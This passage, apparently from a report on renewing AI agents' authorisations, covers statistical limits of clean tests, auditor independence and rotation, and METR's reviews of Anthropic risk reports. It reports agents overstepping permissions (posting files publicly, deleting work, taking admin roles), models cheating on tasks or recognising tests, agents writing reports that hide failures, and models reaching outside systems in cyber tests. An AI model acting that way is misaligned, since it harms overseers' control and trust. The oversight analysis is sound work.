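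According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The gains on unseen attacks suggest that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it had studied. However, Anthropic gives no separate miss rate for those attacks, and it warns against applying the 7% figure to ordinary use because Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses.

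Evaluators have reason to repeat some old tests as well, because an update can make a system miss attacks it used to catch. Suppose that an old version catches 880 of 1,000 attacks and misses 120. An update that fixes half of the misses but loses 2% of the catches would catch 60 more attacks and miss about 18 that the old version caught. A tester who tried only the 120 earlier misses would not find those 18.

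### How much a clean result proves

If an agent fails a fraction p of the time, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The shortcut slightly overstates the bound for small sets. *Physical AI* (2026) gives exact values of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, compared with 15% and 6% from the shortcut. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 at this confidence level takes 299 clean trials, 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956.

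Suppose that the invented utility has 400 urgent leaks a quarter, and that the tester simulates such leaks to see whether the agent sends a crew:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Leaks missed per quarter at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 | 20 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 |

Even 300 clean trials are compatible with four missed leaks every quarter. If the utility sent the agent five unannounced test alarms a day, reaching 30,000 trials would take more than 16 years. A computer simulation is much faster, but its result depends on how closely it resembles the real pipes and sensors.

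A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the utility would need roughly 470 trials to support the same claim of 1 in 100. It would also need enough trials in each setting it wants to make a claim about. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents connected to networks, plans a few hundred runs per condition to show that damage occurs less than 1% of the time. The utility would need about 1,200 trials in total to make a separate claim about each of its four districts.

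### Why trials are rarely independent

The utility might reach 300 trials by writing 30 scenarios and running each one ten times. But if the agent recognises a burst main the first time, it will probably recognise the same burst main the other nine times, so the repeats add little. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the utility's 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 30, and the bound is about 10%. Kaur calls using the effective number in the formula a rough approximation, but it is good enough to show how much the simple count can understate the bound.

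Anthropic's post on auto mode reports another test, in which an outside company ran 72 attacks ten times each, trying to mislead Anthropic's newest models with hidden instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. The upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4% if every attempt were independent, but about 4% if the ten attempts with each attack always had the same outcome. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) cautions against substituting repeated attempts for independent trials. It adds that a reported 0% may hide a few failures if nobody states the number of trials or how they rounded the result. A renewal file should give the number of scenarios, runs and failures.

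Different scenarios can share a weakness too. If the tester builds all 30 from new sensors' readings, the results don't show how the model handles readings from old sensors. Models may also behave differently when a scenario looks like a test, which makes a clean result weaker evidence of how they behave in live use, however many trials the tester runs.

Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found a further gap between tests and ordinary use. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. They may still resemble what real attackers write, which Kaur could not check. But without some reason to think a test resembles live use, a clean result does not establish an upper limit on how often the system fails in practice.

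### Evidence from live operation

A sample of the agent's logs helps because it comes from real work. The utility should draw the sample at random from everything the agent could have acted on, including sensor signals and customer calls, not just from completed jobs.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents still use words in the same way, proposes a useful rule. At set intervals, an auditor draws a new sample of recent events and withdraws a term's certification if the upper bound on disagreement is too high, even if the observed rate is acceptable. Suppose the utility tolerates up to 1% of signals being wrongly ignored, and dispatchers find two such errors in a sample of 300. The observed rate is 0.7%, but the agent fails because the upper bound is about 2%.

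The utility has to decide what to log before the quarter starts. Zhao and colleagues used logs to estimate how often an agent would still cause harm under a rule that stopped it after a suspicious action. When the logs showed the step at which any harm happened, they could certify that the rate was at most 6.4%. Without that detail, they could certify only that it was at most 15.9%, because they could not tell whether the rule would have stopped the agent before the harm. The utility's logs should similarly record when each signal arrived, when the agent acted on it and when a crew reached the site.

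The file should include near misses, even when a safeguard worked. Anthropic describes three that auto mode blocked inside the company. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public website. Another tried to delete work, which would have taken down training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control. None did any damage, but they show what the agents might have done without the block. The utility should list every order that its safeguards blocked or a dispatcher corrected, and the vendor should explain any that recur.

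The lapse plan rehearsal on day 67 supplies the evidence about the fallback. It comes a week after the operations manager submits the file, so staff should add the results before the board meets. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long people take to notice that the system has handed over its work, how long they take to get proper control, and which information reaches them. For the utility, a count of the urgent jobs that went astray during the handover would be especially useful.

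### Which old evidence can stay

Repeating every test each quarter would waste money on parts of the system that have not changed. Hsu and colleagues give each evidence record a fixed period of validity and a list of changes that would void it sooner. They also mention a stricter alternative, in which the record lapses automatically after a set number of days unless somebody renews it on the basis of fresh information. The utility could set limits like these:

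| Evidence | How long it may count |
|---|---|
| A test of the mechanical valve that limits water pressure | 12 months, or until someone alters the valve |
| An independent test of the cloud platform's access controls | 12 months, or until the platform changes |
| Tests of how the agent ranks jobs and sends crews | Until the next renewal, or until its model, instructions or tools change |
| A rehearsal of the fallback | Until the next renewal, or until several dispatchers leave |
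| A recorded failure by the agent | Until new tests show that the vendor has fixed it |

Failures should not expire on the same schedule as successes, because otherwise a vendor could clear a bad record by waiting three months. Old test questions can still be used to check for new faults. Failing a question that the agent used to pass shows that something has gone wrong, but passing it again should add almost nothing to the case for renewal.

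Under Hsu and colleagues' proposal, an independent assessor could test a shared platform once, and the result could be used as evidence for every agent built on it. If the platform then broke its own limits, all those agents' evidence records would become void. A vendor's general tests can also support a renewal, but they can't replace tests of the agent with the utility's own sensors, permissions and staff.

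### Who pays, and when fewer tests are enough

The vendor should pay for the new tests because it is asking for renewal, while the utility should choose the tester and control the scenarios. In its February post, OpenAI described privately written tests as expensive but increasingly necessary. Utilities that use the same agent could share the cost of a common set of tests, though each would still need some local ones, and a leak from one utility would spoil the common set for all of them.

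The invented utility's earlier figures (a 5% chance of a $1 million fault, and a $50,000 cost of stopping the agent) give a rough idea of what testing is worth. If new tests raise the board's catch rate by 20 percentage points without causing it to refuse a safe agent more often, the average gain per quarter is

0.05 × 0.20 × ($1,000,000 − $50,000) = $9,500

That would justify a $6,000 set of tests but not one that costs $30,000.

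A smaller test set is reasonable when the agent has little authority. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 trials without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, compared with 59 for 95% confidence. The lower confidence may be acceptable for an agent that only ranks jobs for dispatchers to check.

The tester can also save money by stopping early. If passing requires 300 trials without a failure, the tester can stop at the first failure, which comes after 20 trials on average for an agent that fails 5% of the time. *Physical AI* cites a method for comparing two robot control systems that needs up to 32% fewer trials because it can stop once the answer is clear. The tester must set the stopping rule beforehand, since adding trials until the results look good would invalidate the 3/n bound.

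After a small change, evaluators can reuse old logs instead of repeating every test. Zhao and colleagues studied two safety rules that would refuse a risky action and let the agent try something else. They used 7,200 logged episodes and reran only those in which a rule would have intervened, starting from saved copies of the agent's workspace. This led to the same decisions as live testing, with about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach those decisions reliably. The method assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent doesn't expect the new rule. When the researchers told the agent about a rule, it abandoned tasks more often than they had predicted from the old logs.

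A few well-aimed tests can provide more evidence than thousands of routine ones. Kaur imagines a procedure that exposes a fault in 90% of unsafe systems and wrongly reports one in 10% of safe systems. Passing it once divides the odds of a fault by nine, which would lower the utility's 5% probability of a fault to about 0.6%. It would take about 4,400 clean results to learn as much from routine prompts that an unsafe system fails once in 1,000 attempts and an acceptable one fails once in 2,000. To find out whether a procedure is that good, the tester has to try it on a system with a known fault. The utility could make a copy of its agent that ignores faint sensor readings and check whether the new tests expose it.

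Kaur argues that, for very rare catastrophes, no affordable number of trials is enough and other kinds of evidence have to support the case. For an agent that controls large valves, the utility would do better to spend money on the separate pressure protection suggested earlier than on more trials.

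## Choosing, paying and rotating reviewers

New tests won't help much if the people who judge the results want the vendor to pass. Anyone setting up a renewal board has to decide who picks the reviewers, who pays them and how long they serve. These decisions are easy to confuse because people use "independent" for all of them. For example, a board member with a strict one-year term may still have been picked by the vendor, and a reviewer drawn at random may have judged the same agent for so long that nothing about it seems odd any more.

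### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to choose and pay reviewers comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures what leaves the chimneys and drains, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm.

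*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared third-party auditors' pollution readings with those independent engineers took at the same plants soon afterwards. The auditors reported that 93% of plants met the standard for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Some auditors probably measured nothing. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

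Gujarat's rules looked strict on paper and already included compulsory rotation, but the audit reports were still dishonest. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, about half of them had a new system with four changes:

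- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

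False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The study's figures suggest that under the old system, auditors reported roughly 35 violations for every 100 that the engineers found, and under the new one roughly 86. The plants responded by polluting less, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, which faced the heaviest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding better auditors, which is encouraging where few are available.

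Because the plants got the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. It also doesn't isolate rotation, since the researchers changed how plants got their auditors, not how long an auditor could stay. The trial does offer some weaker evidence on pay, because reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the others when the accuracy bonus began. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to work best together, because an auditor facing only re-checks would still want a reputation for leniency in order to be rehired, and a low fee might still not cover the cost of taking samples if random assignment were the only change.

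Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the trial doesn't show whether an industry would keep paying for such a fund.

### Selecting and paying the utility's board

At the invented water utility, the vendor wants the agent renewed, and so does the operations manager, who would have to find overtime and extra dispatchers if it stopped. Neither should choose the board. The state's water regulator could keep a list of qualified people and draw names from it at random. The vendor and the manager could object to a name because of a specific conflict of interest, but they could not propose a replacement.

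The vendor could pay a fixed fee into a fund that the regulator runs, before it knows who will serve. Board members would receive the same amount whether they renewed or refused, and enough to let them read the raw records as well as the summary. The earlier invented figures give a ceiling for the cost. With a 5% chance of a $1 million fault and a $50,000 cost of stopping, a board that catches 80% of faults and refuses 1% of safe agents saves, compared with automatic renewal,

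0.05 × 0.80 × ($1,000,000 − $50,000) − 0.95 × 0.01 × $50,000 ≈ $37,500 per quarter

Four members who each work four days at $1,000 a day would cost $16,000, which leaves room for a $6,000 set of tests.

The accuracy bonus is harder to copy, because engineers can repeat a pollution reading within days but nobody can find out that quickly whether a renewal was right. Paying reviewers a bonus for each quarter without an incident would mostly reward luck, and paying them for each fault found would encourage them to report trivial ones.

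Random re-checks suit the utility better because much of the evidence comes from physical inspections. Suppose one crew inspects 60 sites for leaks, and a crew from another utility re-inspects 12 of them, chosen at random. If the first crew invented ten of its results, the second has about a 91% chance of visiting at least one of those sites.

### When the same people come back

Familiarity may make reviewers more lenient even if they have no money at stake. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of factories in 66 countries, all by one large company whose auditors look for problems such as child labour, underpayment and blocked fire exits. The paper compared each factory with itself over time. Auditors found 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before, or about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5. They found 8%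 fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand buying the goods did.

The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors to better factories. The analysis also accounted for factories improving from one audit to the next. But nobody went back to check the results, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The returning auditors may have missed violations, kept quiet about them or learned which ones were too trivial to report.

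Familiarity also has a small effect compared with training. Each extra course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations found, or about one more for seven courses, which is roughly three times the difference for a previous visit. Teams with a longer-serving auditor also found more, although the benefit levelled off. Auditing experience therefore seems to help, but experience of the same site may do slight harm. Utilities that use similar agents could exchange experienced board members instead of replacing them with beginners.

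### Strict and lenient examiners in turn

Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the 1990s, the two have taken turns examining most of these banks every 12 or 18 months and rating their soundness. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation as a natural experiment, because the schedule determined which supervisor came next regardless of the bank's condition. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at state banks with assets under $10 billion.

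Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners then undid some of this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. A renewal board should likewise expect its members to disagree more about whether the vendor is competent than about how many urgent jobs were late.

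States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and a large gap between a bank's state and federal ratings predicted serious trouble later. Leniency may not have caused all of this, because state examiners went easier on banks when local unemployment was high, and a weak economy also makes banks fail. But leniency would have delayed corrective action when banks most needed it.

Both supervisors had overseen these banks in every period before they began taking turns. Supervision became more lenient after the change, so having a strict examiner every other time did not adequately replace having one every time. Banks also seem to have tidied up their accounts a little before federal examinations.

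The utility should therefore not alternate between two separate boards. The vendor could save its riskiest changes for the more lenient board, which could also lift restrictions that the stricter one had imposed. Each meeting should include people from different backgrounds, and the membership should change gradually.

### What newcomers miss

Company auditing has the longest record of compulsory rotation. Some countries make a company change its audit firm after a set number of years, while others require only a change of the partner in charge of the audit. Italy has required companies to change firms since 1975. The United States requires a new partner after five years but has never required a new firm.

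Supporters of rotation argue that a newcomer will notice things the previous auditor stopped questioning, and will object to them more easily. They also expect the outgoing auditor to be more careful in the last year, because a successor will see the work. Opponents reply that a newcomer doesn't know the company well enough to spot its errors, and that an auditor who must leave soon has little reason to learn more about it.

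Research hasn't settled whether mandatory auditor rotation helps. In *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, Florio (2024) classed 43 of 128 studies as favourable to rotation, 41 as unfavourable, 33 as neutral and 11 as mixed. These counts don't measure the size of the effects. Of the 80 studies that looked only at changing audit firms, 52 came from countries that had never required it. Many of these examined how long companies had kept their auditors by choice, which may not show what happens when a company has to change.

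There is more direct evidence from the Netherlands, where 74 of 114 listed companies changed audit firms between 2012 and 2016, mostly because they expected a law to require it. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (De Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld, 2020) concluded that errors were more likely in a new firm's first audit. One survey respondent thought that an auditor needs three years to understand a company properly.

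Falling fees made the problem worse. Among the largest companies, audit fees fell by an average of 9.4% in the new auditor's first year, when it had the most to learn, apparently because audit firms were competing for prestigious clients. At least one company used the change to cut its audit to the legal minimum. A utility that lets reviewers bid for seats on its board could have the same problem, which is another reason for a fixed fee.

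The Dutch results also cast doubt on the idea that auditors become stricter just before they leave. Companies were less likely to issue a profit warning or write down an asset in the outgoing audit firm's last year. These are crude measures of strictness, since a company can issue a profit warning for reasons unrelated to its auditor.

Changing only the audit partner is less disruptive than changing the audit firm, but may also achieve less. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied American companies from 2008 to 2014. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look. Audit firms prepared for the change by having the next partner shadow the current one. An earlier version, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), reported that switching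 firms was more disruptive than switching partners and more likely to affect audit quality.

Federsel (2024), in *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, found a fresh-look effect in Europe when companies changed audit firms, and suggests that gradual handovers within a firm may limit what a new partner can change. A smooth handover may therefore partly undermine a fresh view, because someone who learns a system from a predecessor can also learn to ignore the same things.

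### Loyalty, blind spots and lost knowledge

Rotating reviewers can weaken their loyalty to the vendor and expose kinds of faults that a given review method always misses. But it removes people who know how the system normally behaves.

A simple invented model shows how these effects compare. Suppose 20% of serious faults fall in a blind spot that all long-serving members share. Each of them has a 60% chance of catching any other fault at each renewal. A newcomer has only a 40% chance, but for every kind of fault. If two people review the agent and their chances are otherwise independent, then:

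| Reviewers | Chance of catching the fault at the first renewal | Chance of catching it by the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Two long-serving members | 67% | 80% |
| Two newcomers, replaced each time | 64% | 98% |
| One long-serving member and one newcomer, replaced each time | 69% | 97% |

Two long-serving members do slightly better than two newcomers at first, and catching a problem early prevents a quarter of harm. But the long-serving pair can never get past 80%. The mixed pair does best at the first renewal, does almost as well as the newcomers by the fourth, and requires finding only half as many new people.

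The model favours newcomers by assuming they have no blind spots of their own, but they might share one if they all trained at the same company. It also favours long-serving members less after the vendor switches to a new language model, because some of what they know about the agent's habits will then be out of date.

### A four-period rota

The utility can get the mixed board by overlapping members' terms. In this invented rota, each member serves for four renewals, or about a year, and one seat changes hands at each renewal. Each letter stands for a person, and the number after it is how many renewals that person will have judged, including the current one.

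| Seat | Renewal 1 | Renewal 2 | Renewal 3 | Renewal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water engineer | A, 4 | E, 1 | E, 2 | E, 3 |
| AI tester | B, 3 | B, 4 | F, 1 | F, 2 |
| Safety auditor | C, 2 | C, 3 | C, 4 | G, 1 |
| Dispatcher from another utility | D, 1 | D, 2 | D, 3 | D, 4 |
| Observer without a vote | E | F | G | H |
| Chair | B | C | D | E |

H takes over the dispatcher's seat at the fifth renewal. If the whole board is new, A serves for one renewal, B for two and C for three, so their terms don't all end together.

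Each renewal panel has one new reviewer and three who have judged the agent before. The chair is always the reviewer serving their third renewal, who knows the agent but isn't about to leave. If the four votes are tied, the authorisation lapses, because the burden of proof is on continuation.

The observer's meeting, like shadowing in audit firms, risks passing on old habits. To reduce that risk, observers should read a sample of raw records and write down their own concerns before they meet the other members. They should read the outgoing member's handover notes only afterwards. European rules require outgoing auditors to leave a handover file for their successors. The utility's handover notes should list what the outgoing member found and what they never managed to check.

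A one-year term may be too short. If newcomers spend most of their first two renewals learning how the utility works, terms could last eight renewals, with one seat changing every six months. The utility would then need two new members a year instead of four. Whatever the term length, members should take at least a year off before returning, because two people who keep replacing each other in the same seat would bring in few new ideas.

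### Conflict-of-interest rules in AI audit law

Existing laws deal mainly with the auditor's ties to the company outside the audit. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools and excludes auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who have a financial interest in either. The European Union's AI Act requires some high-risk systems to pass an outside assessment. The assessors must be independent of the developer and its competitors, and may not do consulting work that compromises their judgement.

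The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms and the algorithms they use, does not allow audit fees to depend on the result. An auditor may serve a platform for at most ten years in a row, and may not do related consulting work for it in the year before or after the audit.

All three laws generally let the company choose its own auditor, and the company usually pays. So they resemble Gujarat's old system, with its certificates and three-year limit, more than the one that cut false reports by 80%. They may still work better than the old system if enforcement is stronger and auditors have more reputation to lose.

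Recent frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. It argues that the state needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

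Lawmakers could apply the Gujarat result to the audits planned in Illinois and proposed in the FRONTIER Act. A public body would assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. To be independent, auditors would also need access to evidence, and the developer must not be able to cut off that access after a critical report.

### Finding people who can serve

Strict rules against ties to developers are hard to apply when few people understand AI systems well and many of those who do have worked for a developer or would like to. *Trust but Verify*, for example, lists 18 people as writers or advisers, and one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI. A rule against any past or future link with developers would have excluded both, though their moves are not evidence that either was biased.

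Growth in the industry makes the shortage worse. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi) traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private companies during booms. Oversight bodies may therefore lose staff just as the companies they oversee are growing fastest.

Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state bank examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks later. Concern for the local economy and shortages of money and skilled staff explained more of the leniency. The result may not hold for AI, where a few companies offer many of the best jobs, because banking is an older industry with many possible employers. But it suggests that a review board without enough skill can be as lenient as one with a conflict of interest.

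The water utility has an advantage here, because only one of its four seats needs an AI specialist. It could share a list of specialists with other utilities and set rules according to the kind of link:

| Link | Rule for the utility's board |
|---|---|
| Helped to build this agent | May answer the board's questions but never votes on the agent |
| Owns shares in the vendor or does other paid work for it | May not vote until the link has ended |
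| Used to work for the vendor on something else | May vote two years after leaving |
| Works for a rival vendor | May not vote, because a refusal could help the rival |
| Used to work for another AI developer | May vote after declaring it |
| Might want to work for the vendor | Agrees not to take a job or contract there for a year after the last vote |

The ban on later jobs means the specialist gives up a year of possible work for a few days' pay, so the utility may have to raise the fee to find anyone. If it still can't fill the seat, it could let a specialist with a declared conflict advise the board without voting. The three remaining members would then all have to agree before the agent could run for another quarter.

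## Arguing the case against renewal

A board drawn at random and paid a fixed fee has no reason to favour the vendor, but the file it reads comes from people who want the agent renewed. A renewal scheme can balance this by appointing an adversarial reviewer, or opponent, to argue that the authorisation should lapse.

### What the opponent does

The opponent gets the same file as the board on the same day, with enough time and access to check it independently. The opponent earns more for finding a serious fault and must publish the strongest honest case for letting the authorization lapse. The board has to answer that case in writing before it can renew.

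At the invented water utility, the opponent might work for five days between day 60, when the operations manager submits the file, and day 70. The opponent can read any dispatch record, call customers, send a crew to inspect a street and run tests on a copy of the agent. Suppose that, according to the file, crews reached 97% of urgent leaks within four hours. The opponent notices that the clock starts only when the agent opens a job, and finds 11 customers who had reported leaks at least two days before it did so. Because the 97% leaves out that delay, the board has to explain how it knows that the agent isn't overlooking other leaks, or take away some of the agent's authority.

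To avoid rewarding trivial findings, the bonus should depend on an independent tester reproducing the fault and confirming that it contradicts a claim in the safety case. The opponent should receive the bonus even if the vendor fixes the fault and the board renews. Otherwise, the opponent would have a reason to withhold the fault until it was too late to fix.

With the utility's earlier invented figures, raising the catch rate by 10 percentage points is worth

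0.05 × 0.10 × ($1,000,000 − $50,000) = $4,750 per quarter

An opponent who costs $5,000 must therefore raise the catch rate by about 10.5 percentage points to be worth hiring. If the opponent's arguments also lead the board to refuse 3% of safe agents instead of 1%, the required increase is 12.5 points. That increase is hard to achieve if the board already catches 80% of faults, but much easier if it catches 40%. Utilities that use the same agent could also split the cost of one opponent.

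### Assigned dissent and real disagreement

The Catholic Church used to appoint a "devil's advocate" to argue against making a candidate a saint, and management researchers borrowed the name for anyone told to attack a plan. Charles Schwenk reviewed the experiments on the technique in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk report that earlier research found a similar benefit for groups. That research also found that groups benefited from dialectical inquiry, in which somebody draws up a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the group debates both plans.

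People who really disagree seem to help more than people asked to play that part. Spirituality & Health (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. The other people's arguments were scripted. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low sum, and in some groups a third person argued for a high one. That person supposedly either believed in the high sum or had been asked by the experimenter to argue for it, but the arguments were identical.

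Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocates with real dissenters, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. Their own experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and others did not know the advocate's view. A real dissenter produced better results than the devil's advocate in all three conditions. So a utility that appoints a sincere sceptic as its official devil's advocate may still lose part of the benefit of real dissent.

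In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. But she says that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to disagree, even when the challenger is wrong. An assigned opponent could therefore help a board member who has doubts but doesn't want to raise them first.

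Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports their first choice, and real disagreement among members reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. However, De Dreu and Weingart found that teams with more disagreement about their task tended to perform worse. This may be because struggling teams argue more, but the finding is still a reason to keep the dispute in writing and give it an end date.

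None of these experiments tested whether an opponent finds a hidden fault in a file. Role-playing is probably less of a handicap at the utility, because the 11 customers' calls are in the phone records whatever the opponent believes. Sincerity matters more when the dispute is about judgement, such as whether a fall in urgent jobs is suspicious. To find a sincere opponent, the regulator could ask three candidates to read a sample of records and write down the chance of a serious fault, then appoint the one who gives the highest estimate.

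### Outside reviews of developers' risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest real examples. METR checks whether Anthropic's evidence supports Anthropic's conclusions, but does not argue for stopping a model. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR has also worked with OpenAI, and its progress report (METR, 2025) describes assessing the risks of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release.

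The first review of an Anthropic report, in October 2025, concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR (2025) objected that Anthropic had not specified which tasks it meant, and that the argument did not apply to simple reasoning, such as recognising a test. METR added that the model might engage in "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR still agreed that the risk was low, and Anthropic largely accepted the criticism.

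The review of Claude Opus 4.6 led to more changes. METR asked over two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft after two weeks, and Anthropic revised its report within another week. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones from its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). One significant objection was that Anthropic's argument dealt mainly with dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning (training by reward), though other stages of training might also produce them. The other was that Anthropic should state more clearly, and in a testable form, which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

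METR was still unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals, because the model could probably recognise artificial test scenarios. METR also found that the model had cheated on its tasks in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, although it had not checked both models in the same way. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026).

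METR also disputed a staff survey in which Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five people first gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Four then changed their answers, and the fifth never answered directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. An opponent could have asked Anthropic to question the 11 people who gave reassuring answers as closely.

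METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. These are small changes for a review that ran from early March to late April, when the model had already been public for months. At the utility, the board has to receive the opponent's case before it votes.

More access also allows stronger criticism. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) describes METR's review of part of the August report as "relatively lightweight" because the reviewers worked from the report alone. For another part, METR had about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed employees. KSL reports that METR concluded the public report understated how much Anthropic's AI development was speeding up. The two reviews covered different subjects,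 so access may not explain the whole difference.

Anthropic could veto publication of the spring and October reviews, though METR published all of them. For the November review, METR says Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what was removed. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details could help others speed up too. Similarly, the utility's vendor could ask the regulator to withhold the location of a vulnerable valve, but it should have no power to block the opponent's case.

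Outside review should also happen automatically. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request a review of the August report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic arranged METR's reviews anyway, but a vendor that expects harsh criticism might not arrange any.

### How a system can influence its own review

The water-utility agent could affect the decision without contacting anyone on the board. It may write the quarterly summary and keep the logs, and the dispatchers who give evidence may like working with it. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone. If it mistakenly records a faint leak signal as "no action needed", the record will support renewal.

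Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which agents wrote reports that hid failures, or explained their actions with reasoning that had not produced those actions. They also describe users who mistook fluent writing or citations for signs of accuracy. A board that reads only the agent's account is exposed to both problems.

Collecting raw records for an outside reviewer can reveal gaps in a developer's own search before the reviewer reads anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material requested by METR, an outside organization.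 These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

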